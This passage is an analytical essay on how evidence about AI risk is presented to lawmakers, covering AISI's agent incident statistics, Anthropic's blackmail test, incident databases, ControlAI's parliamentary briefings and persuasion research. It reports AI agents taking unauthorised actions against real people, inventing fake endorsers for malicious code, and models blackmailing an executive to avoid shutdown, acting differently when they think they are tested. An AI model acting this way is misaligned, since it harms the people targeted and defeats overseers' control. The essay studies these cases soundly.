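A later incident in the UK comes with a count of similar attempts, which the Hugging Face case lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and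 AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) would give a confidence interval for the underlying rate. With p = 10/122, n = 122 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The range is 4.5% to 14.4%. So even on favourable assumptions, AISI's data are consistent with both a rate of one run in 20 and a rate of one in eight.

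The average also hides large differences between models. Only two of the seven models AISI tested took unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
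| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

AISI's headline figure was 8%, but it might have been 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and would have been about 1% if AISI had left that model out.

All these intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. AISI says the cases came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One unusual run can therefore lead to cases in several others.

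The bigger problem is that an MP might take 8% as the chance that a chatbot will attack somebody. In the test, AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to attack strangers, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters.

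AISI accepts that its choices helped cause the behaviour, but does not accept that they fully explain it. In some runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests and says it cannot yet estimate how likely such activity is elsewhere. The 8% figure is most relevant to other organisations that run powerful agents with the same freedoms, and even there a different task could produce a very different rate.

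### What a staged test adds

Researchers can repeat a staged test and change one condition at a time to see which ones matter, without waiting for someone to be harmed. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. The incident alone could not have provided this evidence about causes. However, the figure is OpenAI's own, and "can" suggests that the fall is not always so large. A 100-fold fall may also leave many incidents. If the rate dropped from 10% to 0.1%, 20 out of 20,000 agents would still compromise infrastructure.

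The best-known laboratory example of 2025 is Anthropic's blackmail test, from its report *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Leading models from four other companies blackmailed him in roughly 80% of runs or more.

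One objection is that the researchers contrived the situation by giving the model a goal, a threat and a secret, with few options besides blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged this problem, including the possibility that the model used the affair because its presence in the scenario suggested that it should. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

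This objection rules out reading 96% as a rate for ordinary offices. It is much weaker against the claim that the model can resort to blackmail without being asked, because one contrived case can disprove the claim that it never would. Crash tests are also useful, even though few motorists will ever meet the conditions they create. But safety engineers can check crash tests against decades of road accidents, while AI researchers have had very few real incidents to check their tests against.

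The incidents of 2026 have begun to fill that gap. AISI never told its agents to deceive anyone, and it describes the deception it saw as a kind that had been largely theoretical until recently. An MP who dismissed the blackmail test as theatre now has a reason to reconsider. But AISI doesn't know how far its agent understood that the people it targeted were real, so models may have thought they were in a test during some incidents too. Neither incident involved blackmail or showed that the 96% rate from the blackmail test is realistic.

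### Why incident counts rise

A single case can't show how often AI causes harm, but a count of all cases might, and several organisations are trying to produce one. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, that people submit and editors review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a tracker that sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and harm, so a rise in both the tracker and the database is not two independent pieces of evidence.

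All three depend on somebody noticing an incident and making it public. The number they record is roughly:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per unit of use × share reported

Suppose people use AI agents for 10 million hours in one year, with one incident every 10,000 hours, and 10% of incidents reach the news. There are 1,000 incidents, and a database built from news reports records 100. The next year, use doubles to 20 million hours, and 20% of incidents reach the news because journalists are more interested. There are now 2,000 incidents, and the database records 400. An advocate could show a committee that recorded incidents had quadrupled, although actual incidents had doubled and the risk per hour of use had not changed.

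Incident counts can also be too low. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board in May, but the public learned of it only that summer, after the break-in. A company that doesn't report its incidents will look safer in a database than one that does.

It is also unclear what to count as one incident. The Hugging Face incident could be one entry, or 700 if each agent is counted separately. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs and traced most of them to one line of activity, so 19, ten and one are all defensible counts.

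People can still use the databases to find examples of a particular harm or to study who takes responsibility afterwards, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) does. To use them as evidence of a trend, a policymaker would need to know how much AI use had grown and whether people had started looking harder for incidents. AISI, for example, is now rechecking its old tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. If it finds any, the number of known incidents will rise even if no new ones have happened.

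## What happens when lawmakers are briefed in person?

Few MPs will read an incident report or a METR study. If they hear about one in any detail, somebody has probably come to their office to explain it, and that person decides what to say first, what to leave out and what to ask for. The best-documented in-person briefings about AI are those held by ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. ControlAI began approaching UK parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in parliament.

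### How ControlAI runs a briefing

García Martínez, who leads this work, has published detailed advice for other campaigners. It amounts to a briefing in four parts.

1. She starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and shows the lawmaker who signed it. She explains who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
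2. She explains how developers train AI systems, and that inspecting a system reveals little about how it works.
3. She gives examples of misbehaviour, such as Apollo Research's experiments on scheming, which a video explains in under two minutes.
4. She asks the lawmaker to sign ControlAI's campaign statement.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first cites the 2023 warning about extinction. The second praises specialised AI, for example in medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The third calls for the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. An MP can sign the statement without predicting human extinction, because the first paragraph only reports other people's warning.

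García Martínez starts with the list of signatories because a campaigner has little authority of her own. If she opened with "AI poses an extinction risk", the MP would ask how, and she would have to defend a startling claim before she had explained anything. Instead, the MP reads down the names and sometimes remarks on one he knows, such as Bill Gates. She can then ask what is worrying these people. The list works better as an opening than as evidence, because it shows that many distinguished people took the risk seriously in 2023, but not how likely they thought it was or how many of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

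Briefers have to explain how AI models are trained before giving examples of what models have done. Otherwise, an MP who hears that a model deceived its developers may assume that a programmer told it to, or that it must be conscious or evil. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed such behaviour. In her briefings, she avoids jargon and assumes that her listeners know nothing about the subject.

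Lawmakers must also be able to repeat the argument, because colleagues and constituents will ask an MP why she signed, and it isn't enough to say that the briefing was persuasive. García Martínez therefore uses short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built." This is a fair summary of how AI differs from ordinary software, but it leaves out how much developers control. They choose the data and decide which behaviour to reward, and OpenAI says the rewards in one training run may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. An MP who remembers only the slogan could conclude that nobody was responsible for the attack.

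At least some supporters can restate the case. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, of which she is a member, told Fortune that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence while admitting that it could threaten humanity's existence (interview reported in Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She also called for large investments in British AI, which ControlAI's statement doesn't mention. Lord Hunt bases his argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* almost entirely on warnings from company heads, the director general of MI5 and official reports. Berger and Hunt are two of the most committed parliamentarians, so their comments are weak evidence of what a typical signatory remembers.

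### What lawmakers object to

Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads exaggerate AI's dangers to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Bengio and Hinton have given the same warnings, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This answers the suspicion about motives, but the scientists could still be wrong about the dangers.

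Her suggested reply to the parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous is to ask whether boards always prevent harm. Most people quickly admit that they don't. The Hugging Face break-in has since become a more concrete example. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the tests continued.

A staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found this view fairly common among people whose own experience of AI had been unimpressive. She says real examples of worrying behaviour help, but only partly, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch.

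Others were defeatist, asking how governments could manage something as powerful as AI if they can't even remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez argues instead that governments should act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. But acting early only helps if rules made in advance work better than the ones that failed for social media.

Campaigners also have to explain what would stop China from building superintelligence if other countries banned it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, answers that if the US bans superintelligence, it and its allies must also have a shared policy to prevent and deter anyone from developing it anywhere (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). His answer implies that a national ban would not be enough, so an MP who accepts his argument still has to judge whether other governments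 would cooperate.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what action to take, since going home "very aware" would change nothing. García Martínez now mentions practical next steps much earlier.

### How many signed, and what the figures leave out

By May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed a statement containing the word "extinction". Staff and MPs had warned her that nobody would sign a statement with that word in it. They were wrong, although the word may have put off some of those who refused.

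The latest detailed figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories and had held more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on UK parliamentarians. The assessment puts its conversion rate at about 48.5% and concludes that donors should give it more money. The assessors declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied their data and commented on their draft.

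The conversion rate covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when ControlAI met them. It excludes those who signed by email or before their meeting, so it can't be calculated by dividing the 125 signatories by the 160 meetings, which would give 78%. If all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet signed, about 78 of them signed afterwards. The other signatories, about 47 people or more than a third of the total, signed without needing a briefing. If some of the 160 were follow-up meetings, that number would be higher.

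The share of briefed lawmakers who signed rose from about one in three of the first 70 to nearly one in two overall (78 of 160). If ControlAI counted in the same way throughout, about 55 of the last 90 signed, or 61%. García Martínez says the work became easier once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, because they introduced her to colleagues and MPs could see that people they trusted had signed. Her pitch may also have improved, and AI was in the news more. But if many MPs signed because other MPs had, the later signatures are weaker evidence of how convincing the briefing was.

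The parliamentarians who agreed to meet ControlAI were not a random sample of parliament, even though it contacted many of them without an introduction. Introductions probably made the sample more favourable over time, since supporters are likely to introduce colleagues who might agree with them. ControlAI also did not test what anyone understood. A signature shows a public position, and some people may have signed mainly out of politeness or because a friend had.

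The assessment ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine UK campaigns for how quickly it recruited parliamentarians, but the ranking depends on whom we count. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. ControlAI therefore recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, whereas the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in about 12. The Pledge had big advantages, including 61% public support for a referendum before it began. ControlAI's result is still impressive for a small team with an unfamiliar subject, but we can't tell from it how many people would have signed if ControlAI had simply sent them the statement.

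### Briefings with a control group

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes the kind of experiment that ControlAI's figures cannot replace, though it was not about AI. He worked for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in military veterans, in a US state legislature. He does not name the legislature, saying only that it is in the South in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

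In his first experiment, Zelizer selected 76 legislators and 16 bills about veterans. For each legislator, he chose four bills at random, explained them in a private meeting and handed over a short research report on each. The reports covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. He then checked whether legislators were more likely to cosponsor (publicly add their name in support of) the four bills he had explained to them than the other 12.

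| | Legislator–bill pairs | Cosponsorships | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer explained the bill | 304 | 41 | 13.5% |
| He did not | 912 | 74 | 8.1% |

The difference is 5.4 percentage points (confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6), an increase of about two-thirds over 8.1%. At the 8.1% rate, legislators would have cosponsored about 25 of the 304 bills anyway, so the briefings added only about 16 cosponsorships, or one for every 19 bills he explained. Counting signatures after meetings, as ControlAI does, would have credited the briefings with all 41.

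ControlAI's true effect could differ from five points, because ControlAI asks for a signature, whereas Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed the bills. Few MPs would sign a statement about extinction without being shown it, so almost all of ControlAI's signatures probably depend on some kind of contact. It is still unknown how much the 45-minute briefing adds to the request.

Zelizer's briefings had the most effect on legislators who were already inclined to agree. He measured that inclination by how often each legislator had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among those with an average record, the cosponsorship rate was 10.7% with a briefing and 5.1% without. Among those who rarely supported the sponsor, briefings made little difference.

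The legislators seem to have listened to what they were told. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer criticized the bill in his briefings. In the final vote, support was 93% among legislators he had not briefed on the bill and 17 points lower among those he had briefed, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by then. This is only one bill, and Zelizer picked it out afterwards, but politeness to a visitor would not easily explain the difference.

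He repeated the experiment the following year, then combined both years to test whether a briefing also influenced colleagues who shared an office.

| Whom Zelizer briefed on the bill | Rise in a legislator's chance of cosponsoring (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the legislator | 4.5 |
| Only an officemate | 3.5 |
| Both | 11.8 |

The second row fits García Martínez's account of support spreading from one parliamentarian to another. The result is less secure than it looks, because in the first year alone, briefing only an officemate had no measurable effect. The effect also appeared only for bills that reached the floor, where members had to vote. If legislators consult colleagues only when they need to make a decision, support for a statement that never leads to a vote could spread differently.

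García Martínez shows lawmakers a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the UK public wanted developers to prove that AI systems are safe before releasing them. In a 2008 experiment, reported in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about spending proposals and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' views. Polls can therefore change votes, but an MP learns much less about her own voters from a national poll than from a district one, and a campaign that pays for a poll can influence its questions.

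### Whom do lawmakers trust?

In his second year, Zelizer also had an advocate from a veterans' group give some of the briefings. The estimated increase in cosponsorship was 4.4 points for Zelizer's briefings and 0.7 points for the advocate's. Each estimate has a margin of error of about seven points, so that experiment can't show that the messenger mattered.

Stronger evidence comes from *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which describes four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The paper reports no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions, whereas briefings by a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff did have an effect. Legislators may discount even accurate information from someone paid to take a side.

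ControlAI's staff are also advocates, so this finding seems to count against their method. Showing lawmakers the names of Hinton and Bengio may avoid this problem, because lawmakers are then deciding whether to trust famous scientists rather than a stranger from a campaign group. AI risk is also newer to most lawmakers than the subjects lobbyists usually raise, so they may have fewer settled views to defend. Both explanations are untested guesses.

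García Martínez thinks lawmakers trust competence more than confidence. She recommends admitting when a question is outside one's expertise and stating how certain one is of each claim. She also warns against changing the message to suit a party. She says she noticed fewer differences between parties than she had expected, and that a parliamentarian's previous work, or having a child who works in technology, often mattered more than party.

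AI companies can tell lawmakers things that campaigners can't, because only the companies can describe an unreleased model in detail. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The companies have a commercial interest in how Congress responds to both subjects, and outside experts can't check what they told the staff or left out because the briefings were classified.

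The clearest reactions came after a different briefing the same week, about jailbroken models, which people have manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. Committee members saw how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails, and Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind." The demonstration seems to have worked much as García Martínez's backflip would, by letting members see for themselves. It showed them that a model can give this kind of help, but not how often people ask for it or how much more it helps them than a web search would.

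Scientists seem more likely than companies to be believed, since they usually have less to gain from how Congress responds. But they often know less than companies do about the newest models, and they disagree with one another. A lawmaker who meets several experts at once will hear some of that disagreement. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes a House subcommittee's roundtable with executives, academics and think tanks, where Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone believed that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Other members asked about fake pornographic images, energy use, and whether a military AI system might refuse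 an order to kill.

The roundtable gave lawmakers a wider range of views than a single campaigner or company would, but less time to follow any one argument. No experiment appears to have compared how lawmakers respond to the same AI evidence from a scientist, a company and a campaigner. ControlAI's results don't allow that comparison, because its briefings show lawmakers the scientists and the company heads on the same list.

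## How do advocates choose what to show?

An advocate with 45 minutes of an MP's time has to leave out most of her evidence. She must decide whether to describe one case or give a figure that covers many, and whether to talk about human extinction or about harms that voters already recognise, such as lost jobs.

### One case or an average

People remember stories longer than figures, which gives advocates a reason to tell them. The economists Bardhi and Bobkova use a mathematical model that leaves out memory and assumes that listeners weigh all evidence correctly. Even in this model, an anecdote is sometimes the better choice, but only when the advocate needs to persuade few people.

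In the model, an advocate wants voters to approve a policy that will affect each of them differently. The voters are sceptical, and each expects to lose from it. The advocate can reveal either the policy's average effect on everyone or its effect on one person. The policy tends to affect similar people in similar ways, so each voter uses the evidence to estimate its effect on herself and votes yes if she expects to gain. The advocate has to choose before knowing what the evidence will show, according to an earlier summary of the work in the American Economic Association's conference programme *Economic Theory* (2026).

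Bardhi and Bobkova describe two opposing effects. The "umbrella effect" is that everyone responds more strongly to good news about the average than to equally good news about one person. The "wild-card effect" favours the anecdote, because one person's result varies more than an average does and so is more likely to be extremely good.

An invented example with three voters makes this concrete. Anna, Ben and Carla each expect the policy to leave them one point worse off, and each person's result has a standard deviation of one point. Ben has something in common with both women, so his result has a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. Anna's and Carla's results have a correlation of only 0.25 with each other. A voter who sees new evidence changes her mind like this:

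new expectation = old expectation + w × (evidence − what she expected the evidence to be)

The weight w on an anecdote about Ben is the correlation between the voter's result and Ben's. The weight on the average is the covariance between the voter's result and the average, divided by the average's variance.

| | Ben | Anna and Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the average | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Weight on the anecdote about Ben | 1.00 | 0.50 |
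| Chance that the average persuades them | 12% | 9% |
| Chance that the anecdote persuades them | 16% | 2% |

Ben has to move up by at least one point to vote yes. The anecdote moves him that far if his result is at least one point better than expected, which is one standard deviation and happens 16% of the time. The average needs to be only 0.92 points better than expected, but it varies less (its standard deviation is 0.78), so it persuades him only 12% of the time. Anna and Carla give the anecdote half as much weight, so Ben's result would have to be at least two points better than expected to persuade them.

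The advocate should use the anecdote if she needs only one vote. If she needs two votes or all three, the average is four times as likely to succeed as the anecdote.

According to the conference summary, an advocate with a single anecdote should always feature the median citizen, and anecdotes become more attractive the more alike the voters are. As the advocate adds anecdotes, their combined effect approaches that of the statistic. Bardhi and Bobkova also let the advocate choose how many people to average over. The best evidence is then a "local statistic", which covers a group somewhat larger than the smallest group that could win the vote.

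Applying this model to AI takes some inference, because its voters consider how a policy will affect themselves, while lawmakers decide for other people. If a committee chair alone decides whether an AI security bill gets a hearing, an advocate needs to persuade only her, and a documented AI-assisted attack on a hospital in her constituency is a good choice of evidence. That attack would matter much less to most of the members of parliament who later vote on the bill, so a national figure should work better for them. A local statistic for the chair would be the number of hospitals in her region that had suffered such attacks. The obesity trial found that many local policymakers say they want local data.

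Bardhi and Bobkova also consider which case an advocate should pick, in the *Supplemental Appendix for "The Power of Anecdotes"* (2026). In this simpler model, a policy either succeeds or fails in each case, and a single listener accepts it if she expects a high enough share of successes. A successful case raises that expected share by:

rarity × reach, where rarity = √((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the chance of success the listener assigned to the case beforehand, and reach measures how closely the case is tied to all the others. A failure lowers the expected share by reach divided by rarity.

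Suppose two cases each have a reach of 0.1, and the listener gives the first a 20% chance of success and the second an 80% chance. The first has a rarity of 2, so a success raises the expected share by 20 percentage points and a failure lowers it by five. In the second, a success raises the share by only five points and a failure lowers it by 20. An advocate for a new AI safeguard would therefore gain more from a success at a company that attackers target constantly than from one at a company they ignore. But a company so unusual that it resembles no other has little reach. In the examples Bardhi and Bobkova work through, the advocate should pick the case most likely to succeed among those whose success would persuade the listener.

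### Why a lawmaker should discount a hand-picked case

In both models, the advocate picks a case without knowing how it turned out. A real campaigner usually collects cases, reads them all and then picks one. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues analyse this situation in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022).

A sender has several true anecdotes, each of which equals the truth plus some random noise. She can't invent or alter any of them, but she chooses which one to send. The listener then takes an action, and each of them loses more the further it is from her own ideal:

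listener's loss = (action − (truth + listener's preference))²

sender's loss = (action − (truth + sender's preference))²

The sender and the listener both want the action to follow the truth. For example, they may agree that more dangerous AI needs stricter rules, but at any level of danger the sender wants slightly stricter rules than the listener does. This small difference gives the sender a "persuasion temptation" to pick an anecdote that makes AI look more dangerous than it is. If she has many anecdotes to choose from, she will send one close to the most extreme, even though she almost certainly has another that would show the listener nearly the exact truth.

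A listener who expects an advocate to show extreme cases can correct for it, so on average the advocate does not shift the listener's beliefs. But extreme cases are an imprecise guide to the truth even after the correction, and both the advocate and the listener end up worse off.

Suppose a lobbyist wants a minister to spend more on AI than she would choose to, and has true reports on how much AI raised output at 100 firms. The average gain is 20%, and the results form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The best of the 100 reports will typically show a gain of about 45%. A minister who takes it at face value will think the average gain is more than twice as large as it is. A minister who knows he chose the best of 100 can subtract 25 points and get 20%, with a standard error of about four points because the best result varies from one set of 100 reports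 to another. If he had shown her the most typical report, the standard error would have been about one point.

To make this correction, she has to know how many reports he had. The best of 1,000 reports would typically show about 52%, so she would have to subtract 32 points instead of 25. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the listener knows how many anecdotes the sender had, how widely they vary and what the sender wants. An MP may know what a lobbyist wants but rarely knows the rest, so she should ask how many cases he looked through before he picked this one.

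A listener may also do better with a poorly informed ally than with an expert who has different aims, because the expert knows more anecdotes and so has more extreme ones to choose from. This applies when extreme anecdotes are fairly common, as they probably are with AI incidents, where most do little damage and a few do a great deal. This could partly explain why nonpartisan staff influenced state legislators in the experiments by Camp and colleagues while lobbyists did not. It also means that a lawmaker who listens mostly to her own side is not necessarily closed-minded.

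The problem disappears if the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing anecdotes. She will then send the most representative one, however much her aims differ from the listener's. *Persuading with Anecdotes* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, requires that the listener can observe the rule. AISI came close to this when it reported that agents took unauthorised action in ten of 122 runs, because readers could also see how many runs had no such action. A campaign group could publish all its cases and explain how it chooses which ones to bring to meetings.

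Real politicians probably correct for selection less than the listener in the model. The officials in Cruz's hospital experiment gave one patient's story more weight than the complaint rate printed beside it, although no advocate had picked that patient for them. Communicators seem to expect this. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) cites research by Thaler and others, which found that experts are much more likely to use words instead of numbers when they want to persuade than when they want to inform.

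### Extinction or everyday harm

People who agree that AI could cause human extinction still disagree about whether to say so. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that the risk is real but argue that warnings about it have failed to mobilise the public. They recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships instead, to create public demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risk.

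They give three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward example for them because they accept that it influenced both public opinion and policy. They answer that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it implies that people can face a mortal threat if it is familiar enough, so the avoidance of death can't be the main obstacle.

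Advocates' best evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 US adults. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

Messages about jobs scored highest overall, and those about children also scored well and varied least. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, although 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth. The paper's abstract lists mental health among the concerns that engage people, but this theme scored poorly in the test. One mental health message, a personal story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the theme's average. The other two mental health messages were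 picked as best about as often as worst.

A ranking can't show how well any single message works, because one of the six themes would come last even if all six led people to protest. Participants also only compared sentences, and nobody checked whether they later wrote to anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues also report a reason to doubt their top theme. In focus groups, people worried a lot about jobs but rarely connected this to political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

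They also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, whose death led to a lawsuit. The timing suggests that these stories interested people in regulation. But the evidence is a single rise after one burst of news, and searching takes far less commitment than campaigning.

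ControlAI's 125 signatories are the main evidence on the other side. They show that many lawmakers will publicly endorse a statement that mentions extinction.

The two results are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues showed members of the public a sentence on a screen, while ControlAI briefed lawmakers in person. National threats are also part of a lawmaker's job in a way that they aren't for most voters. People still disagree about whether lawmakers' support is worth much without public pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues think that when voters don't rank an issue highly, lobbyists and officials largely decide the outcome. In their June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked AI below problems including war, climate change and unemployment.

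Nobody appears to have randomly assigned lawmakers to hear about either extinction or everyday harms from AI. The Schiffs' email experiment comes closest, but it compared emails about ethics with emails about economic competition, and it measured only attention.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics object to extinction messages even if they work. A *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a view that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. The same article adds an objection from poorer countries, that rich countries'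 fears about the future can draw attention away from people there whom AI and misinformation already harm. Dozens of members of the House of Lords have since signed ControlAI's statement.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

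This is good evidence that worrying more about one danger doesn't make people worry less about others, at least shortly after they read a headline. But committee time is fixed. A committee that gives three of its ten AI sessions to extinction has seven left for fraud, bias and everything else, even if every member has become more worried about all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the result leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

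Critics also claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of this argument. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, rather than the fear causing the investment. And more investment wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms, since companies worry about harms that damage their brands. These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that a busy legislature can deal with every danger at once.

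The choice of subject also affects what kind of law a listener considers. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare texts from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, calls for international action to halt or strictly limit AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen sees regulation as an obstacle to progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms, wants affected communities to shape technology or refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each story narrows the options that governments take seriously. They read only one text from each camp and did not measure any effect on governments, so their argument is better treated as a warning than as a finding.

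An advocate who fears extinction but prefers to talk about jobs may win a retraining programme, and a campaign about children may win age checks for chatbots. Neither would limit the development of superintelligence. Everyday harms make good evidence for her if one law, such as a duty to test AI systems before release, would address both those harms and the risk of extinction. If not, she may use up a lawmaker's interest in AI on a law that does nothing about her main concern.

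### What the choice can cost later

If a case turns out to be false, a correction won't fully undo its effect. Musolff and colleagues asked 1,500 people to guess what share of a made-up company's evaluations were positive. Participants saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short story that supported it. Some then learned that the verdict was about another company, so their guesses should have returned to the starting point. Their guesses were still off from that point by about one percentage point if they had seen only the verdict, and by 4.2 points if they had also seen a story.

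The stories had this residual effect even when participants knew from the start that they were irrelevant. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them. Because the effect is small, an unscrupulous advocate would gain little from telling a false story that is later exposed. An MP who repeats the story in a debate and then has to withdraw it is unlikely to meet that advocate again, and she may warn colleagues she would otherwise have introduced to the advocate.

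The way an advocate tells a story matters. When Musolff and colleagues replaced stories that praised or criticised a company with neutral ones, those stories had no more effect after being debunked than debunked verdicts did. In the memory experiment by Graeber and colleagues, people still recalled neutral stories much better than statistics a day later. These results suggest that neutral stories keep much of the advantage in memory that stories have over statistics, and do less damage if they prove wrong. However, the results come from separate experiments, which tested members of the public on companies and consumer products.

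Forecasts carry a different risk, because even a sensible one can turn out wrong. If an advocate makes five independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one fails. An opponent can then quote only the failure, just as a sender in Haghtalab and colleagues' model picks the most extreme anecdote. The advocate can protect herself by stating each prediction's probability when she makes it and keeping a public record of them all. This won't help much with a lawmaker who remembers only that she said something would happen by 2027 and it didn't.

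Repeated warnings might also tire people out, but the polling evidence is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of the public who say they are concerned about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, which doesn't look like fatigue or growing alarm. They also cite polls that suggest concern about AI harms is falling. No study seems to have followed the same lawmakers through repeated warnings about AI.

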